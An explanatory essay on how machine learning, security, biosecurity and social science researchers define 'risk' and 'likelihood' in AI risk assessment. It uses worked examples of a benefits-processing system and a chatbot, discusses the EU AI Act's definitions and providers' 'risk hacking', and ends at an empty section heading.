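# Do machine learning and security researchers mean the same thing by risk and likelihood?

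## Four research communities and the documents they share

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could cause, how probable that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers do it before releasing a model, and governments and independent researchers do it to decide what rules or safeguards a model needs. Its methods and vocabulary come from older fields. Machine learning researchers, cybersecurity specialists, biosecurity specialists and social scientists all write about risk, likelihood, threats and evidence, but each field developed its own meanings for these terms while working on a different problem. Members of all four fields now contribute to the same documents, and readers cannot always tell which meaning applies.

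Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define "risk." The committee worked for four years and gave up. In its final report, it suggested that authors define risk in their own way, provided they explain their definition clearly.

### The problem each community grew up with

Machine learning research developed around reducing errors on data. A researcher chooses a loss function, a formula that scores how far a model's output is from the intended one, and adjusts the model until the average score over many examples is low. Much safety work on language models takes the same approach. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers collect a large set of requests that a model should refuse, then train the model to be less likely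 to answer them. A typical worry is distribution shift, where the cases a model encounters in use differ from the examples it was trained on.

Cybersecurity developed around intelligent intruders, who study a defence and attack its weakest point. Averages are of little use in describing them. Qi and colleagues note that in security research on AI, a single attack that gets past a proposed defence is often enough to discredit it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks the security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to damage or steal it, and a weakness that the adversary can use. The usual aims of security are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter the data or the system) and availability (they cannot shut the system down).

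Biosecurity deals with rare disease outbreaks that may begin when someone releases a pathogen on purpose or when one escapes from a laboratory. Specialists have few past cases to count, so they reason about the steps a person would have to complete to cause an outbreak and what makes those steps easier. This reasoning has already affected product releases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The concern was what a person could do with the model, which a score for the model alone does not establish.

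Social scientists start from harm as people and institutions experience it, such as a family wrongly losing a benefit, a hiring system disadvantaging a group of applicants, or a public that stops trusting what it reads. Many of these harms have no single moment of failure and fit poorly into older engineering definitions. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) take as their baseline safety science, which counts harms to human health, property and the environment. They find that writers on AI now also use "safety" for systemic injustice, mental wellbeing and human extinction. They call this widening "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, and decline to say whether it is progress. Two assessors can count different numbers of harms in the same system because one of them uses the wider definition.

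### Where they meet

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and its senior advisers include the machine learning researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the safety engineer John McDermid. Other shared documents come from developers. A safety framework sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A system card or model card accompanies a particular release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these cards as the main way to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations, safety tests and safeguards. Red-team reports record deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Risk taxonomies sort possible harms into classes, such as the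 *International AI Safety Report*'s malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

The reading lists are mixed too. The bibliography of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes a study of nuclear reactor accidents, an engineering standard for safety-related electronics, a security checklist for software (STRIDE) and a taxonomy of AI risks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, brings all four communities together most fully. The Future of Life Institute publishes a web edition of the Code's part on the most advanced models as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the Code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. For evidence, the chapter suggests benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), red teaming, uplift studies (which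 measure how much a model improves a person's performance at a task), expert interviews, and surveys or community consultations with ordinary people. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix such as "unlikely" by "high", or a percentage range for probability with a euro range for harm. A developer can therefore combine a test score, a successful attack and a survey finding into the single word "unlikely", which doesn't show what evidence it is based on.

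### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and exposure

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observes that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different connotations in the fields they come from. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, mention a real incident that helps to distinguish these terms, in which some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox.

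The snake in the mailbox is the hazard, a possible source of harm whether or not anyone intends it. The people who put it there are the threat, which in security means an actor or event that could exploit a weakness and cause harm. The vulnerability is that weakness, here a mailbox that anyone can open. Exposure is the extent to which people or valuable things come into contact with the hazard, and here the man reaches into the mailbox once a day. A lock would have removed the vulnerability, while collecting the mail at the post office would have removed the exposure but left the snake where it was. If the snake had crawled in by itself, the man would have faced the same hazard, but a security specialist would have had no attacker to study.

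Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups, which is a hazard. The assessor turns this into a risk assessment by adding a severity ("critical", which covers injury to several people) and a likelihood ("occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten).

"Vulnerability" can have different meanings even within one document. The Code's chapter uses it for a model whose guardrails an attacker can remove and a model that a thief can copy, both of which a security engineer would recognise. It also uses the word for the social or ecological environment that a model might affect. An engineer who reads "high vulnerability" may look for a flaw to repair, while a sociologist may think of a community with few means of protecting itself.

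### Safety and security

Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. English has two, but English speakers disagree on how they differ. Khlaaf distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety stops a system from harming its surroundings, and security stops hostile surroundings from harming the system. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intent, and compare the difference to a problem in sending messages. Static may garble the text by accident, and a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, will reveal the damage. But a person who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that engineers judge safety against the risk that a society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's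 owner writes.

These distinctions can classify the same case differently. When someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack, it is a safety problem by direction, because the harm goes from the system to the outside world, but a security problem by intent, because the person means to do harm. The choice of word has practical effects. Qi and colleagues report that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

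The same paper uses the distinction to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Critics say that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model produces are naive and impractical, so they are little cause for concern. A security researcher can agree with that assessment of the instructions and still count the jailbreak as a security failure, because the guardrail was supposed to block the request and did not.

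### A common yardstick

Comparing statements from four fields requires a form into which a reader can translate all of them. Kaplan and Garrick proposed one that has lasted. Anyone who asks about a risk, they argued, is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

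R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan later gave the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01 per cent and consequences of $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. Because the consequence can have several parts, nobody has to convert injuries into dollars to record them. This is a considerable advantage for a group that includes both security engineers and sociologists.

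Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as a set of pairs, (s, x), which is their definition of risk without the probabilities. Under these definitions, a list of everything that could go wrong with AI describes only hazards until someone adds likelihoods.

The set also preserves differences that are lost in a single number. Suppose one accident has a probability of 1 in 100 and would kill one person, and another has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and would kill 1,000. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 0.01 for both. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to treat the two as equal, though they are equal under some formal definitions of risk.

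Critics of the US Reactor Safety Study, an early assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, objected that an analyst can list only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, which is true of every such list. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a category for "other" scenarios and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. They also pointed out that the list for any alternative to building reactors would have the same gap. Adding the category makes the ignorance explicit without reducing it, and for AI, which has little historical data, the category may be large.

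*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the triplet to AI and finds that most published estimates measure only what a model can do. It argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, since the score leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and with what result. The EU Code requires its signatories to go further by developing scenarios and then estimating probability and severity, the three parts of the triplet.

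### Two meanings of "how likely"

The middle term of the triplet can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given the evidence, that something is true or will happen, and it applies equally to events that occur once or never. Kaplan and Garrick held that both ideas are sound and that most of the confusion comes from calling both "probability". They connected the two ideas with a lottery in which someone draws a coupon blindfolded from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They defined "probability 0.632" as the confidence a reasonable person has in drawing 632 or lower, whether the subject is a coupon or tomorrow's horse race.

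Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests and 30 of them draw a harmful answer. The rate of 0.3 per cent is a frequency, and another team can check it by repeating the test. An analyst might also estimate a 0.3 per cent chance that a terrorist group will carry out an attack with the model's help next year. That figure would look the same in a table, but it is a degree of belief, and no one can check it by repetition because next year will happen only once.

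Many questions about AI concern a frequency that is still unknown. Before a model's release, for example, nobody knows what share of its answers in real use will be harmful. For such cases, Kaplan recommends stating a range of possible frequencies and how much confidence to place in each. In his example, if a hundred laboratory mice receive a low dose of a chemical and none falls ill, a high rate of illness becomes very improbable, but telling one very low rate from another would take thousands of mice.

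A degree of belief also depends on what a person knows. The man in Los Angeles would have said that reaching into his mailbox carried no risk, and anyone who had seen the snake go in would have said it was risky. Both would have meant the same thing by "risk", but they had different information.

### A test for translation failures

A translation failure occurs when competent readers from two communities draw different conclusions from the same statement because they give its words different meanings. The disagreement over the mailbox is not a translation failure, because resolving it requires telling the man about the snake rather than defining any words. The test for a suspected case is to replace the disputed word with what each reader takes it to mean, spelling out the scenario, the kind of likelihood and the consequence. If both readers then accept both longer statements, the original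 wording caused the disagreement. If they still differ, they disagree about facts or values.

A machine learning researcher may read the sentence "The likelihood of a dangerous answer is one in a million" as an average over ordinary use and conclude that the model is very reliable. A security specialist will want to know which request produces the dangerous answer. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs by accident once in a million times may be one an attacker can trigger every time. The specialist may therefore find no reassurance in the sentence.

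Written out in full, the sentence becomes two statements. About one in a million requests from ordinary users gets a dangerous answer, and a person who knows the right wording can get that answer on every attempt. Both readers can accept both statements, so the case meets the test for a translation failure. How many people will look for the wording, and whether the answer would help them do harm, are questions of fact that the original sentence did not address.

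## What each community calls risk

A set of scenarios, with their probabilities and consequences, describes a risk but doesn't show whether it is low or high. To judge that, an assessor has to choose which scenarios to count and how to combine them, and the communities' standards and theories differ on these choices.

A city office uses an AI system to read handwritten applications and decide who qualifies for help with rent. It processes one form from each of 10,000 applicants a year. Two per cent of applicants have a hand tremor, and the system often misreads their writing.

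| Applicants | Forms | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hand tremor | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 40 | about 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Applicants with a tremor send in 2 per cent of the forms but receive 60 per cent of the wrong decisions. Someone who knows how the system works could also cause a wrong decision on 90 per cent of the forms by adding a few faint marks to the scan, a weakness that ordinary use does not reveal.

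### An average over cases

In statistical learning, the theory behind machine learning, the risk of a system *f* is its expected loss:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here *x* is an input, such as a scanned form, and *y* is the correct answer. The loss function *L* scores the system's answer f(x) against *y*. E stands for the average over the data distribution, which means all the cases that could come up, each weighted by its probability. As Vapnik explains in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), nobody knows this distribution, so researchers use the average over a sample of *n* cases instead. That average is the empirical risk:

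R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk the probability of error. For the benefits system, that is 0.01, or 1 per cent. Vapnik's example was a network that read handwritten digits from the US mail. Better methods cut its error rate from 5.1 to 3.3 per cent, while people misread about 2.5 per cent of the digits. A researcher who compares the benefits system with figures like these would call its risk low.

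Expected loss measures harm only if the loss function measures harm. Suppose 80 of the office's 100 mistakes are refusals of people who qualify, and 20 are payments to people who do not. If a researcher scores each wrongful refusal as 10 and each wrongful payment as 1, the risk for the same system and forms is 0.082.

A low empirical risk may also fail to carry over to new cases. Vapnik showed that a very flexible system can make no mistakes on a small sample and still err often afterwards. He therefore added to the empirical risk a margin that grows with the system's flexibility and shrinks as the sample gets larger, and he called the total the "guaranteed risk". This is an upper limit on the error rate that holds with a chosen level of confidence, not a danger that is certain to occur, as an outsider might think. The limit also assumes that cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution,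 but an attacker has no reason to choose cases that way.

Machine learning researchers can describe the tremor group's problem with the same formula by averaging over fewer cases. Vapnik proposed a "local risk" that counts only inputs near a chosen point, because one system may not predict well for all inputs. The benefits system's risk is 0.30 when averaged over only the forms of applicants with a tremor.

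### The worst allowed input

Adversarial risk replaces the loss on each input with the largest loss an attacker could cause by changing that input within set limits:

R_adv(f) = E[max L(f(x′), y)], where x′ ranges over the allowed changes to x

For the benefits system, the allowed changes are faint marks on the scan, and the adversarial risk is 0.90. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that adversarial risk is still a risk in the ordinary sense, an average loss, but with a harsher loss function. Here 0.90 is the share of forms on which an attack could succeed, and it doesn't measure how many people will try.

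Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain why researchers want such a measure. A model with a low expected risk can still perform arbitrarily badly on any single input, which matters where even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. They also define a stricter measure, worst-case risk, which is the highest loss on any possible input. With the simple loss, the benefits system has a worst-case risk of 1, the maximum, because it gets at least one form wrong even without an attacker. A machine learning researcher can therefore correctly report the system's risk as 0.01, 0.90 or 1, depending on which definition of risk they use.

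Researchers can seldom compute the largest loss exactly, so they run an attack and report the resulting loss. This tends to be too low because a weak attack misses changes that a stronger one would find. One defence for image classifiers had achieved 75 per cent accuracy under its original evaluation, but a stronger attack by Uesato and colleagues reduced that to zero. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reviews several competing definitions of adversarial risk, including some in which the attacker alters individual inputs and others in which the attacker shifts the whole distribution. A reader needs to know the definition, the allowed changes and the attack before comparing two adversarial risks.

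### Probability and severity of harm

Safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, advises writers of international safety standards. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. "Harm" here has the narrow meaning used in safety science, which is damage to health, property or the environment. The probability depends on whether people encounter the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm.

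Under this definition, a wrong decision on a form is only a step towards harm. The harm might be that someone wrongly refused loses their home and falls ill. If appeals correct 70 of the 80 wrongful refusals in time, at most 10 applicants in 10,000 suffer that harm. The safety engineer's probability is then no more than 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the machine learning researcher's figure, but it is the probability of a much worse event.

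Neither figure is enough to call the system safe. Khlaaf stresses that a system can meet its specification and still cause harm, so hitting an accuracy target does not prove safety. The ISO/IEC guide tells assessors to estimate the risk to the affected user group and to consider "vulnerable consumers", including people at greater risk because of age, literacy or physical condition. Applicants with a tremor fit that description, and they may also find it harder to write an appeal. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and ties what is tolerable to the current values of society, which an engineer cannot determine from a test result.

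In biosafety, the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) also combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of its consequences. CIPedia's glossary entry *Risk* includes a narrower definition from the Council of Europe, in which risk is the estimated probability of damage if a specified dangerous event occurs. This leaves out both the severity of the damage and the chance of the event. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards notes in its *Risk Lexicon* that some regulators use the likelihood of breaking the rules as a stand-in for the likelihood of harm, so a "high-risk" firm may simply be one that they expect to fail an inspection.

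Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act repeats Guide 51's definition of risk almost word for word. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act applies it to harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include data protection and non-discrimination. A lawyer can count a discriminatory refusal as harm even if the applicant wins an appeal and keeps the flat, while an engineer who follows Guide 51 may find no harm.

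### Uncertainty about objectives

Organisations that manage many kinds of risk often use a broader definition. ISO's risk management vocabulary (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and adds that the effect can be positive, negative or both. ISO 31000, its general risk management standard, uses the same definition, and the EU Agency for Railways reproduces it in its glossary entry *Risk*.

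If the benefits office aims to answer every applicant within a week and stay within budget, its manager may expect the system to help and call the risk low, despite the hundred mistakes. This is harder to justify under a note in ISO's vocabulary that relates objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties. A manager who counts applicants among those parties has to include what they lose when judging the risk.

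Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI, where the harm can reach far beyond the developer, and they report that many experts object to counting gains as "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content, because Guide 51 is about protecting people.

Touzet and colleagues add that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability. In that sense, an office that knew it would make exactly 100 mistakes every year would have no risk, despite the losses from those mistakes.

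### A threat that exploits a vulnerability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on computer security. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens an entity, typically a function of the event's adverse impact and its likelihood. The assessor identifies threats, the vulnerabilities they could exploit, and the resulting damage. The guide lists human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threats, as well as attackers.

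In the guide, information security risks arise from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. When the benefits system misreads an unaltered form, nobody has stolen data, tampered with it or shut anything down. A security assessment may therefore not cover the system's 1 per cent average error rate or its 30 per cent rate for applicants with a tremor. A security specialist who reports a low risk may never have considered these errors.

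The 90 per cent figure belongs in the assessment as evidence of a vulnerability. The risk depends on who could exploit it and what damage would follow. If applicants upload their own scans, someone could sell altered forms to people who do not qualify, and the office could lose a lot of money. If only two trusted clerks have access to the scans, a specialist might report a serious vulnerability but a low risk.

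Security writers also differ among themselves about what risk means. NIST's online glossary entry for "risk" lists more than twenty definitions from its publications, many of them nearly identical. One is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and another, from cryptography, is the highest acceptable probability that a fake message passes a check. NIST's entry for "threat" includes the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, which other documents would call a likelihood. IT Law Wiki records a computer security definition of risk as an "expectation of loss". A machine learning researcher would recognise the phrase but would average the loss over inputs, whereas this definition refers to the loss from a particular threat exploiting a particular vulnerability.

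### Risk as people judge it

Social scientists have studied what people mean by risk. In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths, but lay people also gave weight to dread, lack of control, unfamiliarity and the potential for catastrophe.

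When researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths instead of risk, their answers were broadly similar to the technical estimates. Much of the gap therefore came from what each group included under "risk", rather than from lay people having the numbers wrong. Slovic thought the public's wider idea of risk reflected legitimate concerns. Applicants to the benefits office might likewise accept the 1 per cent figure and still call the system risky, because they did not choose it and cannot see how it produces its decisions.

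In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked which dangers a society worries about in the first place. No society can attend to every danger, and Douglas and Wildavsky argued that the selection reflects a society's institutions and whom its members are ready to blame. Their examples include the Lele of what was then Zaire, who lived with many serious diseases but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. The dangers a society selects can be real even if it overlooks others. For example, an office that investigates fraud but keeps no record of wrongful refusals will find the 20 mistaken payments but miss the 80 people it turned away.

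How harm is distributed among individuals also matters. Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), cite a distinction made by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Under what Starr called an individual value system, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the total time disabled is the same. Suppose the benefits office made applicants renew every month and its error rates stayed the same. A person with a tremor could expect three or four wrong decisions a year and anyone else about one in twenty years, a difference that an average over all forms would not show.

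Starr also argued that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and West use this argument to criticise AI companies for setting their own limits. They question who has the authority to call a risk low, and better measurement by the companies would not settle that question.

Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024), in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, interviewed five practitioners about risk in their daily work: a former employee of a medical regulator, three employees of a medical device company and a security expert who works on cars. The security expert recalled safety engineers who signed off a braking system and insisted, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle." In fact, machine learning augmented all of its roughly twenty sensors. Five people are too few to represent their professions, but the case shows how any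 of the formulas above can fail, since an assessor cannot estimate the probability of a failure in a component that nobody knows is there.

### The rights objection

Some legal scholars doubt that a formula can deal with fundamental rights at all. Gasiola and colleagues report these scholars' argument that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction. On this view, a right marks a boundary that public and private bodies may not cross. If the benefits system discriminates against disabled applicants, fast and correct service for 9,800 other people does not make up for it, and even averaging the two groups is a mistake.

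Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts often compare interferences with rights. A court that lets data protection outweigh a company's freedom to do business has ranked the two, and an EU court put a monetary value on one violation when it awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his data. They accept that money does not suit rights such as free expression, and propose using an ordinal scale for these, which ranks harms by severity without measuring the differences between them.

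This answers part of the objection but creates another problem. Multiplying a probability by a rank is not meaningful, because a harm of rank 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a harm of rank 2. Anyone who accepts ordinal severity needs another way to combine it with probability.

### What "combination" means

The AI Act requires a "combination" of probability and severity without explaining how to combine them. The most direct reading, Gasiola and colleagues write, is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results:

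Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

This is expected loss, where the loss is harm. The authors object that an extreme harm with a tiny probability can count as a minimal risk.

A "severity-first" assessor estimates how bad each harm would be, then estimates probability only for harms above a chosen severity. A "probability-first" assessor does the reverse. The order can change which harms a regulator acts on. Suppose a regulator acts whenever probability times severity exceeds 0.5. One harm has a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 1, which gives 0.9. Another has a probability of 0.001 and a severity of 1,000, which gives 1. The regulator would act on both. But if the regulator first discarded every harm with a severity below 100, only the second would remain, and if it first discarded every harm with a probability below 0.1, only the first would remain.

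Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first. It bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with some exceptions, however improbable the harm in a given case. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas where the harm could be severe, and Article 6(3) then lets a provider show that a particular system poses no significant risk. This reading also works when harms can only be ranked by severity, since the assessor needs to know only which harms are above the threshold.

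The evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive. The legislators may have banned a practice because they judged its harms to be both severe and probable. Some bans also mention probability directly. For example, the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies if significant harm is "reasonably likely".

The authors add a further step, in which the regulator balances the risk against the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. They note that the Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons. This step describes well how the Act decides what to allow, but it fits less well as a reading of "combination" in Article 3(2), which mentions only probability and severity. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an assessor first estimates the risk and then separately evaluates whether it is tolerable.

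### Risk hacking

Companies have a reason to prefer readings that give their systems a lower risk classification, since that brings fewer duties. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing definitions or measurements that make a system look less risky than it is. For example, a provider might report the chance of harm per interaction instead of per year. The researchers found no official calculation method that would prevent this, either in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines.

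They also warn that a provider could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. In the benefits system, for example, a random test of 100 forms has about a 55 per cent chance of including no wrong decisions for applicants with a tremor. The provider could then truthfully report that the test found no errors in that group.

Gasiola and colleagues attribute the zero to a frequentist view of probability, which is a little unfair. A careful frequentist would treat the zero like Kaplan's hundred healthy mice and report only an upper limit, which is about 3 per cent for 100 independent trials at 95 per cent confidence. The loophole comes from letting a provider report the zero without the limit.

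### One definition or several

A single definition would make risk hacking harder and let readers compare assessments. It would also keep the public from being misled by borrowed terms. Khlaaf warns that when AI developers use established safety terms loosely, people may believe a system has met standards that it hasn't. ISO publishes its vocabulary to promote common terms for the same reason.

Yet ISO's introduction accepts that specialists may need to replace its terms with those of their own discipline. Researchers training a model need a quantity they can calculate thousands of times, and they can't calculate "the current values of society" that way. Agreeing on a meaning in English would not be enough either. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an international technical dictionary, notes that the French *risque* can also mean the source of harm, which English speakers call a hazard.

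An organisation can get much of the benefit of a single definition by defining its terms within each assessment. NIST asks organisations to write down their risk model, including its terms and how they relate, so that different experts can get the same result from the same data. This works even if the next organisation uses another model. The Society for Risk Analysis committee recommended something similar when it gave up on a common definition.

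Gasiola and colleagues favour asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability. An assessor of the benefits system could extend this to risk as a whole and report the 1 per cent average, the 90 per cent under attack and the 30 per cent for applicants with a tremor, each with its definition. The law still classifies a system as either high-risk or not, so a regulator who asks for several estimates also has to say in advance how those estimates will determine the classification. Otherwise the provider can choose the most convenient estimate.

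## What a likelihood statement leaves unsaid

Most definitions of risk include a likelihood, but a single word or number can't show all the choices an assessor made in reporting it. ISO's risk management vocabulary defines likelihood broadly as the "chance of something happening", whether someone measures or judges that chance, and whether they state it in figures or in words. It notes that some languages have no direct equivalent and use their word for probability instead. In English, the word is ambiguous because statisticians gave it a technical meaning about a century ago.

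### Statistical likelihood

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the technical meaning in the early 1920s. Statistical likelihood is the probability of the data that researchers observed, assuming that a hypothesis *H* is true:

L(H) = P(data | H)

Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and none has a harmful outcome. If the chatbot's true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, the probability of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, it would be about 0.90. These probabilities are the statistical likelihoods of the two rates. They measure how well each rate fits the result, so they need not add up to 1. A rate of zero fits best, with a statistical likelihood of exactly 1, but 1,000 conversations do not make it certain that the chatbot never causes harm.

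A risk assessor wants to know how probable each rate is after the test, which also depends on how credible each rate was beforehand. An assessor who thought the two rates equally credible, and ruled out all others, should now give the higher rate a probability of about 29 per cent, not 37 per cent. One who gave it 10 per cent before the test should now give it about 4 per cent.

Machine learning researchers use "likelihood" in its statistical sense every day, because developers train a language model by adjusting it to raise the likelihood of its training text. A researcher who writes that further training reduced "the likelihood of a harmful response" may mean the probability that the model assigns to one particular text. That probability can fall a long way while the model keeps giving the same harmful advice in other words. A footnote in NIST's guide to risk assessment explains that "likelihood"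 in the guide is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and expert judgement, not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

### Event, period, population and conditions

A likelihood in the risk assessor's sense can be ambiguous even when it is a precise number. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who announces a 40 per cent chance of rain. This could mean that it rains at some point on 40 per cent of days like this one. It could also mean that each minute of the day has a 40 per cent chance of being wet, in which case some rain is almost certain. Or it could mean that it will definitely rain, but over only 40 per cent of the area.

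People who hear the same probability can attach it to different events. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where a majority gave the forecasters' own meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, people preferred the reading that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, followed by rain over 30 per cent of the area.

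Gasiola and colleagues distinguish the probability that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm from the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year. The first is usually low, but the second is much higher because the chances accumulate over all its users and over time.

A hypothetical chatbot causes one harmful outcome per 100 million conversations. Its 50 million users each hold 20 conversations a year, or a billion in total, so the expected number of harmful outcomes is ten a year. If they occur independently, the probability of a year without any is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

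| Event | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| A given conversation has a harmful outcome | 1 in 100 million |
| A given user experiences one during the year | 1 in 5 million |
| At least one occurs today | about 2.7% |
| At least one occurs during the year | about 99.995% |

All four figures are correct. A user deciding whether to ask the chatbot a question needs the first or second, and a regulator deciding whether to prepare for an incident needs the fourth. A developer who wants to reassure people can choose the first, the kind of risk hacking Gasiola and colleagues warn about. They add that small harms can accumulate, as when a reader sees many social media posts that may each affect their mental health only slightly.

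The last two figures depend on harmful outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that all the harm comes from faulty software updates, that there is a 1 in 10 chance of a faulty update in any year, and that each one causes 100 harmful outcomes. The long-run average is still ten a year, or one per 100 million conversations, but the likelihood of at least one harmful outcome in a year drops from near certainty to 10 per cent. To calculate the yearly likelihood from the rate, a reader also needs to know whether harmful outcomes occur singly or together.

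The population matters because an average can hide a group with a much higher rate, as it did for the benefits office's applicants with a tremor. The conditions matter too, because the rate applies to one version of the model, with its safeguards working, used by people who are not trying to cause harm. It is little help in predicting how the model will respond to an attacker who chooses what to ask.

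A complete likelihood statement therefore names the event, the period, the population and the conditions. It also helps to know how cautious the estimate is. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can report the upper end of a probability's plausible range to be safe, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. The gap can be large. If the developer of the imaginary chatbot had checked a random sample of 100 million conversations and found one harmful outcome, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of harmful outcomes a year would run from about 0.25 to 56. The likelihood of at least one in a year is about 22 per cent at the lower end and almost 100 per cent at the upper end.

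The US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), describes each level of probability twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. "Remote" means that an accident is "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", while for the fleet it means that an accident is unlikely but "can reasonably be expected to occur". A developer could describe the probability of a chatbot accident in the same way, once for a single conversation and once for a year of use by everybody.

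Public warnings about AI often omit the probability. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August 2026 open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The headline of *Cyber chief*, a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline gives an event, a country and a period, but no probability. It also doesn't specify whether one failed attempt would fulfil the prediction or whether an attack has to cause damage.

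### Words for probabilities

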